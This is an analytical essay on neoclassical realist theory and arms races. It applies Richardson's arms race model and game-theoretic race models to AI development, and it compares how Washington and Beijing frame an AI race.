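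Sebastian Rosato and Joseph Parent shared Narizny's dissatisfaction with the school but thought scholars should take international structure, rather than preferences, more seriously. They studied the great powers from 1816 to 1990 and found that these states responded promptly to others' military build-ups and innovations about 80 percent of the time. They found only six clear cases of balancing through alliances, five of them in wartime. They concluded that domestic variables are needed only to explain the few cases in which a great power failed to respond.

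If they are right, underbalancing is less common than Schweller believes. But a prompt response can still be far too small or far too large. The American missile build-up would presumably count as prompt balancing, although some of its supporters were responding to a gap that did not exist. A high rate of response also doesn't prove that outside pressure caused the responses, since some governments might have armed anyway for domestic reasons.

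Only Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman defended neoclassical realism directly. They argued that states have many goals but put survival and autonomy first, because they could not achieve the others without security. Leaders can focus more on other goals when outside threats are weaker. They cited the decisions of Australia, France, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to join the American "war on terror" after the attacks of September 2001 as evidence that outside pressure can override domestic differences.

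Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman also made an exception for leaders about to lose power, who may temporarily sacrifice some security to save themselves if they think the damage will be small. This is realistic, but it weakens the claim that security comes first unless we can tell beforehand which leaders feel that endangered. Narizny answered that the three had not addressed his main objection. He was largely right, because showing that outside pressure matters does not provide a rule for when domestic politics matters too.

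Linde Desmaele gives a better answer in the forum on these questions. She argues that domestic practices result partly from earlier international competition. A state copies a successful army or bureaucracy, adds it to what it already has, and creates officials who want to keep their jobs and may resist the next reform. But a state that adapts badly will eventually fall behind. Desmaele can therefore argue that structure matters most over the long run, while domestic politics explains the timing. Her argument works well for armies and ministries, but less well for goals such as Hitler's, which went far beyond anything Germany's position required.

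### What foreign policy analysts had already studied

Scholars in foreign policy analysis have studied governments' decisions since the 1950s. They examine the psychology of leaders and small groups, governments' decision-making procedures, and relations between leaders and the public. Kaarbo (2015), in *A Foreign Policy Analysis perspective on the domestic politics turn in IR*, objects that theorists of international relations, including liberals and constructivists, largely ignored this research when they turned to domestic politics.

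Kaarbo partly blames her own field. In the 1960s its leading figures sought a general theory of foreign policy, and when that failed, many researchers retreated into studies of single countries. Neoclassical realists also made some use of psychology. Taliaferro, for example, drew on prospect theory.

Kaarbo's alternative begins with leaders' subjective understandings, and she thinks all other causes act through them. But Germany's strength in 1940 decided what happened to France whatever French ministers had believed about it, so a theory of decisions still needs a separate account of their results. *Neoclassical realisms vis à vis other theories of foreign policy* (2024) makes a related distinction and defends neoclassical realism as an explanation of policies rather than of the process that produces them. *The Nexus of Power, Culture, and Elite Interactions* (2025) is more sympathetic to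 Kaarbo's concern and criticises neoclassical realists for treating ideas as fixed. It proposes adding interactions among elites to an already long list of variables.

The neglect Kaarbo describes matters in practice because foreign policy analysts have spent decades working on measurement. Margaret Hermann, for example, developed a method of scoring leaders' traits from the words they use in interviews. A researcher can apply it to interviews a leader gave before a crisis, and so avoid inferring the leader's beliefs from the decision those beliefs are meant to explain.

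### Which variables should matter when?

In *Neoclassical realist theory of international politics* (2016), Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell made the most systematic attempt to answer the charge that neoclassical realists pick their variables after the fact. They sorted domestic variables into four groups and connected each group to the time available for a decision.

| Group | What it covers | When it should matter most |
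|---|---|---|
| Leader images | What the foreign policy executive believes about the world, its rivals and its own country | Crises, when a few people decide quickly |
| Strategic culture | Lasting, widely shared assumptions, such as when force is acceptable | Crises and longer-term planning |
| State–society relations | How far society trusts the government and goes along with it | Policies that take months or years and need public support |
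| Domestic institutions | Rules about who decides and who can block a decision | Policies that take months or years and need formal approval |

The theory also distinguishes situations by how clear outside signals are and how restrictive the environment is. Signals are clear when leaders can easily recognise a threat or opportunity, tell how soon it will arrive and see which response is best. An environment is restrictive when the threat or opportunity is large and close, so few responses make sense. It is permissive when the threat or opportunity is smaller or further off, which leaves leaders more choice. Clarity and restrictiveness can vary separately. For example, a country may be in great danger while its intelligence services disagree about where the danger lies.

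Domestic politics should have the least influence when signals are clear and the environment is restrictive. If signals are clear but the environment is permissive, legislatures and interest groups have time to bargain over the response. If signals are unclear, leaders have to guess, and their existing beliefs have more influence on how they interpret the signals. These predictions extend Ripsman's earlier argument that a severe and immediate threat limits the influence of domestic groups.

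American missile policy after September 1961 fits these expectations. The intelligence had become much clearer and showed the United States ahead, so Congress should have had considerable influence on the number of missiles. McNamara's reported remark that he could not take a smaller figure to Congress suggests that it did. But an example like this is easy to find when one already knows the history.

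Truman's order to send the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait is a better test because two neoclassical realist arguments lead to different expectations about it, and the records could show that at least one is wrong. Truman gave the order within two days of North Korea's invasion, so Ripsman and colleagues should expect the beliefs of a small circle to explain it better than the need for public consent. Christensen explains it largely by that need. If the records support Christensen, the decision counts against the 2016 framework. If they show that Truman and his advisers were thinking mainly about the fighting in Asia, Christensen loses some of his evidence.

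The framework's weak point is how to measure the clarity of signals. A researcher who sees leaders disagreeing might conclude that the signals were unclear, and then use that to explain the disagreement. To avoid this, the researcher would have to judge clarity from the information that reached the government, such as the number, consistency and reliability of intelligence reports, and not from the leaders' reactions.

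### What does a "filter" do?

Many neoclassical realists say that domestic conditions filter systemic pressure. Rahman's *A Review of Neo-Classical Realism* (2021), for example, describes international imperatives as filtered through state structure. The metaphor is useful, but it doesn't distinguish a mediator, which carries the effect of outside pressure, from a moderator, which changes the size of that effect.

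Suppose a rival adds 100,000 soldiers to its army. If intelligence officers detect only 60,000 of them and the government adds 60,000 of its own, the intelligence estimate is a mediator, because the rival's growth changed the estimate and the estimate changed policy. Now suppose two governments both know the true figure and want to match it, but one can recruit 80,000 soldiers and the other only 20,000. Their state capacity is a moderator, because it determines how much each one responds but the rival did not create the difference between them.

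Mediators and moderators require different evidence. To show that an estimate of a rival's strength is a mediator, a historian should find that it changed after the rival's army grew and before policy did. Testing a moderator such as state capacity means comparing states that faced similar pressure with different capacities. Regime type will usually be a moderator, because a neighbour's military build-up rarely turns a democracy into a dictatorship, although E-IR, an online publication on international relations, includes it among the variables that "mediate" the effect of the international environment.

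A domestic factor may also be a separate cause of the policy. If an army lobby wins 20,000 more soldiers every decade whatever other countries do, it isn't carrying or changing outside pressure. The coalitions in Snyder's account of Germany worked partly like this. A filter can only let something through or hold it back, so a researcher who calls the lobby a filter has already assumed that the policy began with outside pressure.

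The distinction also narrows the dispute over perceptions. Legro and Moravcsik accepted that a realist can trace leaders' perceptions back to material power without inconsistency, which would make those perceptions a mediator. Their objection applies when perceptions change without a change in power, or the reverse.

The same factor, such as state capacity, can be a moderator in one period and a mediator in another. In 1853 Japan's weak central government limited how it could respond to foreign pressure. By the 1870s that pressure had prompted Japan's leaders to build a stronger state, which made later policies possible. A researcher therefore has to choose the period first and then say which role state capacity plays in it.

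### A fair test

Some defenders of the school are less concerned with strict testing. *Neoclassical realist research program for the 21st century* (2026) brings together six traditions within the school in a guide to "abductive" research, in which researchers go back and forth between the evidence and possible explanations until they find the best fit. This is a sensible way to develop an explanation, but the case that suggested it can't be an independent test of it.

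A fair test needs a baseline recorded before the outcome. For Britain in the 1930s, one candidate is the army budget that senior officials proposed in 1934. But officials may exaggerate what they need, as the American armed services did during the missile gap, so it would be better to compare several estimates from people with different interests.

The researcher should also score the domestic variables before learning how the state responded. This is difficult for historical cases, because anyone who knows enough about interwar France to judge its divisions also knows that it fell in 1940. One solution is to give coders documents that predate the decision, with names and dates removed, and have other people score the policy. For current rivalries, the researcher can publish the scores and predictions now and check them later.

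The cases have to include successes as well as failures, as Rosato and Parent's figure shows. Suppose threatened states responded promptly to 80 of 100 military build-ups. A rule that ignored domestic politics and always predicted a prompt response would be right 80 times. Now suppose a theory of domestic division correctly identifies 10 of the 20 failures, but also predicts failure in 10 of the 80 cases where the state did respond. It is right about 10 failures and 70 responses, so it is also right 80 times. A historian who studied only the failures would see that the theory explained half of them, but would not notice that it predicted no better overall than the rule.

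Tests of the theory should also compare it with a purely domestic explanation. Legro and Moravcsik complained that neoclassical realists usually compare their work only with Waltz's, which makes any domestic variable look like an improvement. If party interests alone predict military spending as well as party interests and foreign threats together, the systemic part of the theory adds nothing.

The most useful cases are those in which a particular theory makes a risky prediction. For Schweller's theory, these include divided governments under serious threat. For the 2016 framework, they include sudden crises with clear signals, when it predicts that an interest group or legislature can rarely change the direction of policy within days.

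## When does domestic politics speed up a race, and when does it slow one?

A country can end up with a larger army than it needs because its intelligence service overestimates a rival's army, or because an army lobby always wants more soldiers. The rival's response may then set off another round. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began describing this process in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. We can use his model to work out exactly when a domestic condition amplifies a race, by raising the arms both sides end up with, and when it damps one.

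### Richardson's arms race model

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations for two countries, A and B, which have x and y units of arms:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two stocks of arms grow. Country A builds faster the more arms B has (ky) and more slowly the more it already has itself (−ax). It also adds a constant amount, g, that depends on neither. Richardson called a and b "fatigue" and g and h "grievance". A neoclassical realist could read the letters this way:

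- k and l are how strongly each government reacts to the other's arms, which depends on how its leaders perceive the rival.
- a and b are cost and resistance at home, such as taxpayers who object or a legislature that withholds money.
- g and h are the domestic drive to arm that would exist whatever the rival did, such as the army lobby's.

Smith points out that a and b could equally represent the speed at which a government moves toward a target, or bureaucratic inertia, and the equations would look the same.

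Setting both rates to zero gives ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving these two equations gives the levels at which both countries stop building:

x* = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y* = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

If a and b are positive, the countries settle at these levels when ab is greater than kl, meaning that resistance at home outweighs the two reactions. When kl is greater than ab, arms grow without limit. Richardson suggested that such growth could lead to war, though Smith adds that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy.

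The table works through an example. The numbers are purely illustrative, in arbitrary units, and do not describe any real pair of countries.

| Values | A's arms | B's arms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: a = b = g = h = 1 and k = l = 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Both react more strongly: k = l = 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Only A reacts more strongly: k = 0.8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Only A has more resistance at home: a = 2 | 0.86 | 1.43 |
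| Only A has more domestic drive: g = 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

If neither country reacted to the other, each would have 1 unit, so the rivalry accounts for half the arms at the starting point. Raising k and l from 0.5 to 0.8 more than doubles the arms on both sides. It has the same effect as making each government overestimate the other's arms by 60 percent. During the missile gap, some American forecasts of Soviet missiles were wrong by far more than that.

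When A's resistance doubles, B's arms fall by more than a quarter, even though nothing has changed inside B. A lobby that doubles A's domestic drive raises B's arms by a third. A's leaders could then cite B's build-up to justify the weapons their own lobby already wanted.

Some of the earlier historical cases fit this scheme. The coalition Snyder described raised Germany's g. The senators who blocked American expansion after the Civil War raised a, and Truman, on Christensen's account, lowered a by adding aid for China to the Marshall Plan. The effect of such changes on the other country depends on l. If l is zero, B keeps the same arms whatever happens in A.

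### Reaction or domestic drive?

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as his model predicts when the reactions outweigh the resistance. But it could have grown the same way if arms manufacturers and their political friends had been gaining influence in each country, or if both sides had been responding to a third party. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who called the action-reaction explanation "highly dubious, if not completely false" and thought that each country's armaments policy had its own momentum.

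Later researchers estimated the equations statistically and found only limited support. The equations seemed to fit India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have ended around the time both became nuclear powers. The estimates also depend on how researchers measure arms, which exchange rate they use and how long they assume a government takes to react, so researchers have many chances to find the answer they expect.

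This uncertainty matters to anyone who hopes restraint will spread. If B arms mainly for domestic reasons, A will save money by cutting back but shouldn't expect B to follow. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A foreign policy executive that stops to think might see that part of the rival's build-up is a response to its own.

For AI, the model's x and y are better read as yearly effort, such as spending on research or computing power, than as the capability of the resulting systems. Weapons wear out and cost money to maintain, but a company that cuts its research budget keeps the knowledge it already has. Two countries could therefore both reduce their effort and still end up with more capable AI every year.

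### When the first to finish wins

The historian Joseph Maiolo, whom Smith cites, observed that arms races, unlike athletic races, have no clear finish line. A race to build AI would have one if the first team to build a powerful enough system gained a decisive advantage. Nobody knows whether it would. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assumed that it would and asked how much safety the competing teams would give up.

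In their model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds AI first. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not care which team succeeds, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

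When n teams race without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, which measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has only made its own system less safe. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. Teams therefore take more risks when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when skill matters less relative to cutting corners.

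Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The values in the table come from their formulas with μ = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
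| Every team knows all of them | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Halving enmity lowers the danger in every row, but domestic politics could raise enmity instead. A politician who persuades the public that a rival's success would be a catastrophe raises e, and the model then implies less safety even though nobody's technology has changed.

Teams that know nothing about capabilities are always safest in this model, because a weak team doesn't know it needs to take risks. But when enmity is low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own, since a team with a clear lead can see that it has room to be careful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) likewise finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. It also finds that races are usually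 more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on who wins.

When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the leader's own parliament requires safety of 0.4 and the rival knows it, the rival will choose safety just below 0.1 and win, because it prefers a 10 percent chance of its own success to the leader's success, which it values at zero. The chance of disaster then rises to about 90 percent. A stricter rule of 0.8 would let the rival win with safety just below 0.5, which would lower the chance of disaster to about 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out this case, but it follows from their assumptions. A country that would rather lose than be reckless may therefore reduce the danger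 with a strict rule but increase it with a mild one.

The result depends on the rival being willing to gamble. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before it catches up if hostility is only moderate or if the state is not very capable. A laggard that is both capable and very hostile is more worrying.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in such a race. The experiment paired 338 participants, who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps but added to the risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

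Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that people who generally disliked risk would play more safely, but neither prediction held. When they explored the data afterwards, they found that the best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was weaker and depended on which other variables the analysis included. The finding about opponents closely resembles Richardson's reaction term, although it comes from an exploratory analysis of individuals playing a game, who did not answer to cabinets or voters.

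### Can one side slow down alone?

How much a leader can slow down depends on how quickly its rival could catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. A follower with the leader's computing power and no need to copy would close it in 4.4 months. Better security that halved the rate of copying would give the leader about three more months.

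In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, and to 27 percent if both countries pause. So the leader can get nearly all the benefit of a joint pause by pausing alone, provided it restarts before its rival overtakes it.

Other forms of one-sided restraint also backfire in this model. Gan considers a monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that researchers must use an older AI model to develop the next one. Both reduce the danger from the leader's programme but raise the global chance of catastrophe, to 97 and 87 percent respectively. They slow the leader most toward the end, when the systems are most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up and develop dangerous technology of its own. A legislature that looked only at domestic companies could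 choose either rule and think it had made the country safer.

These percentages come from an illustrative scenario and depend heavily on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, for example by taking defensive action against the other. Under that assumption, a two-year pause by both countries reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent. If the second country carries on until it finishes too, the chance is 79 percent.

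A long pause also makes the leader's position harder to judge. After two years of mutual restraint, the visible gap in capability would be the same as at the start. But the follower's computing power would have kept growing, so the follower could catch up in under six months if it secretly resumed development. A leader that watched only the gap would think it had twice as much time to respond as it did.

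Whether a competitor wants to slow down is a separate question. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, v, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

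In this model, the answer depends on the danger of racing, expressed as a single "effective hazard". If the hazard is below (1 − v)(α − β), lasting joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because each firm would do better by racing. If it is above (1 − v)α, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1.

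Between the limits, both racing and restraint are possible. The firms would be better off if they both slowed down, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down itself. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing, because it gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety. Domestic politics might make the most difference here, since a credible rule that keeps a firm matching its rival's restraint could move both from racing to the safer outcome. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms.

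In this middle range, hidden progress can make restraint harder to maintain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival finds out. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safer, but their teams have no mutual restraint to enforce and use information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also use information to check whether the other side is still holding back.

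### Is slower safer?

Even without a rival, a pause can increase overall risk if it starts too late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the danger of keeping an existing model in use from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause stops the second but prolongs the first, while safety research continues. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative risk during the wait and reduces later risk by 0.201. A pause that begins after month 12.8 adds more risk than it removes, because the model already in use is by then dangerous itself. Computing power that accumulates during a pause could also make progress very fast once the pause ends, and even an early pause could increase overall risk if faster progress is disproportionately dangerous.

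Domestic politics may well favour a later pause, which is the worse timing. Voters and legislators are more likely to demand a pause after an alarming event, and such events are more likely once AI systems are powerful.

The harder disagreement is over whether restraint is dangerous, which depends on why the rival is arming. Schweller would call restraint toward an unappeasable rival underbalancing. In Richardson's terms, such a rival has a large grievance term (h) and a small reaction to our arms (l), so it arms whatever we do. British restraint in 1934 did little to slow Hitler, who had his own reasons to rearm. But if a rival is racing mainly because we are, the same restraint lowers the danger to both sides, and politicians who block a crash programme help their country.

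With AI, a rival might use a lead to coerce other countries, and at the same time the rush to stay ahead of that rival might cause someone to lose control of the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the race as a game between two states and looks for the costs at which a moratorium serves a state's own interests.

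A simplified calculation shows how such a threshold works. Suppose losing control of AI would do a country 100 units of harm, and racing carries a 20 percent chance of it but keeps the rival behind. Pausing cuts the chance to 5 percent but gives the rival a 50 percent chance of getting ahead, which would do L units of harm. The expected harm is 20 from racing and 5 + 0.5L from pausing, so pausing is better if L is below 30. Two officials could agree on every technical estimate and still disagree about the policy because one puts L at 20 and the other at 40. The second official may be right about the rival, or may be repeating an estimate from an agency or company that would benefit from the race.

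## Do Washington and Beijing see the same AI race?

How much harm a country expects from falling behind depends on what its leaders think the race is for. They may want to be first to build the most capable AI system, or they may want to spread AI through their own factories, hospitals and offices and sell it to other countries. In the race for capability, the usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, followed by superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Being six months late could be disastrous in that race if the first system gives its owner a lasting advantage, but it matters much less in a race for adoption, because a latecomer can still buy or copy the technology.

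In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the belief behind the capability race the "dominance doctrine". People who hold it expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing until the leader can easily disarm its rivals. People who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to automate a great deal of work without overturning the balance of military power, so they have more reason to worry about productivity and exports than about who is first.

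### What the two governments wrote

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", in July 2025. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the plan's first line: "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The officials who wrote the plan defined winning largely by adoption rather than capability. They argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction".

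China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guidelines in August 2025. According to Transformer, they do not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The five-year plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but sets no particular course. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a single breakthrough.

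| | American AI Action Plan | Chinese AI Plus guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Global dominance in AI for the United States and its allies | Economic growth, higher productivity and better public services |
| Main means | Less regulation, faster construction of data centres, exports of American technology | Adoption across industry, science, consumer products and government |
| Sign of success | Other countries use American chips, models and standards | Use of intelligent devices and AI agents above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 |
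| Other countries | Allies to supply and a Chinese rival to beat | Partners for cooperation, with the United Nations in a leading role |

Both documents are therefore mostly about adoption. The Americans describe adoption as a contest that someone else must lose, whereas the Chinese describe it as national development. But China has also set competitive goals, such as the aim in its 2017 AI plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Public documents are weak evidence of what leaders believe, since a government that thought AGI would decide the balance of power might prefer not to say so.

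If adoption is the real contest, it is unclear who is ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the United States the advantage in computing power and models, but expects China to do best in applications because it is already so good at building factories and infrastructure. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is less sure, having found China weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies widely than by inventing them first. If he is right, China's leaders have chosen the contest that matters most, but China is not especially good at it.

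The descriptions also affect each other. Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for AI governance in Shanghai and called for "global solidarity". Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America who was there, recalled a Chinese participant saying that the American plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

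### Is the race a fiction?

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, the Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke denied that China had joined the capability race. They argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. In their view, the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

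Transformer supports this account, though it isn't an independent source, because its author has written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh. It adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state programme would need, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. That comparison understates China's ambition. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's primary objective, and in February 2025 Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, though American companies were still spending far more.

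People who tell the race story have often gained from it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The Air Force's missile forecasts in the late 1950s raise the same suspicion of self-interest. But companies have used the same story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cited the danger of Chinese AI to call for tighter limits on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. We can't predict which policy a company will want from the race story without also knowing what the company sells.

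In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh also questions the strong version of the race, which he says assumes that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can then keep its advantage indefinitely. He accepts that these assumptions could become true at some point, but other writers are more doubtful. A commentator for the Lowy Institute expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if American ones reach superintelligence first. Two legal scholars writing in Lawfare think AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, as it does in Gan's model.

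The claim that China isn't racing to AGI is the best supported part of the argument, but it describes a policy that could change quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) says more cautiously that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Ferguson and Ó hÉigeartaigh can both be largely right, since two countries can compete seriously over AI without both trying to build AGI.

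### The Biden White House

American officials acted on their fear of what China was doing, whether or not that fear was accurate. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies. The next month the government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Sullivan later told The Wire China (2026) that even before ChatGPT's release that November, he and his colleagues believed that AI would transform almost everything and that computing power was central to leading in it. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, he had also gathered officials in 2022 to plan for an AI arms race with China, including the possible arrival of AGI.

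Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Biden's senior officials were blunter in private and calculated every move to keep China from winning. The report paraphrases unnamed officials, so Sullivan's account is better evidence. He was also less certain about what the winner would gain than the report suggests. On PBS he described a headlong race to powerful AI as one scenario among several, and said that even then the winner would take "a heck of a lot" rather than everything.

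The chip controls are hard to explain as a favour to industry, because they reduced American companies' sales and Nvidia opposed them. Transformer traces them to officials who came from a small circle of think tanks and advisory bodies, some with ties to AI companies. Those origins are compatible with sincere fear, since officials may believe an argument they first heard from someone with an interest in it, but they don't show that the fear was accurate. Sullivan's account is evidence of American perceptions, not of what Chinese leaders intended.

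In June 2025 Axios called the need to stay ahead of China in AI a rare belief that Trump and Biden shared. Yet in December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to Chinese customers. Sullivan thought this made no sense, because China's biggest problem was a shortage of computing power and America was solving it. The sale makes more sense if the race is for adoption. David Sacks had argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to develop its own. The two administrations agreed that China was the rival but adopted nearly opposite policies, partly because they had different races in mind.

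### What shapes the Chinese response?

Chinese leaders have shown great urgency about AI, much of it over dependence on foreign technology. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China had to become self-reliant in AI, including its chips and basic software. The state had set up a 344 billion yuan semiconductor fund in 2024, and in January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years to finance the AI industry.

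China's response to Nvidia's H20 is more revealing. Nvidia had designed this weaker chip for China, and Washington allowed its sale again in July 2025. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it, citing security risks, although Chinese developers were short of computing power. A government that wanted the fastest route to AGI would probably have welcomed the chips, while officials who mainly feared dependence had good reason to turn them down and keep customers for Chinese manufacturers.

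The chip shortage makes China's aims harder to judge. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI suits China's strengths, which include its industry, its data and a large supply of mid-level talent. China's leaders may prefer adoption, or they may be making the best of too few chips. If scarcity is the reason, an end to the worst of the shortage should lead the state to support much larger training projects. Otherwise, most of the extra chips should go to applications.

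Private laboratories could also draw China into a capability race that its government never chose to enter. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and several Chinese founders want to build AGI whether or not the State Council mentions it. But the government can stop a company abruptly. In November 2020, it halted the record share sale of the financial technology firm Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

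The Party's control over information probably slows products more than research. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment. The rules exempt research and systems that companies do not offer to the public, so a laboratory can train a model first and deal with the censors later, although this still takes time from other work.

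Local governments also compete for AI companies with subsidies, cheap land and vouchers for computing time. A common explanation is that local officials win promotion by delivering growth. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders with faster-growing economies were more likely to be promoted between 1979 and 1995. But in 2012 Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no such effect among the party elite, for whom connections to top leaders, education and tax collection mattered more. Xi suggested in July 2025 that the competition had gone too far, asking whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

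In Richardson's terms, local competition adds to China's domestic drive, because cities would spend this money even if the United States did nothing. But this competition might also slow the race for capability, because training a leading model takes a great many chips working together, and dozens of cities that each build a modest data centre scatter those chips. This is an inference from how developers train models. Reports of how much local capacity stands idle vary widely, so we cannot say how much the scattering hinders Chinese developers.

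The evidence is thinnest on what Xi and his closest colleagues believe. The Politburo debates in secret, so outsiders depend on speeches, party journals and the opinions of advisers. Sullivan can at least explain in an interview what he feared in 2022, even if he puts his own decisions in a good light. No Chinese official of comparable rank has given such an account.

### One dialogue with two names

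The two governments had little practice discussing AI. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "the lowest of low hanging fruit", but said it still took a year to negotiate.

In September 2026 Xi spent three days in Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The White House named the talks the U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. It also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report in Greek. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term.

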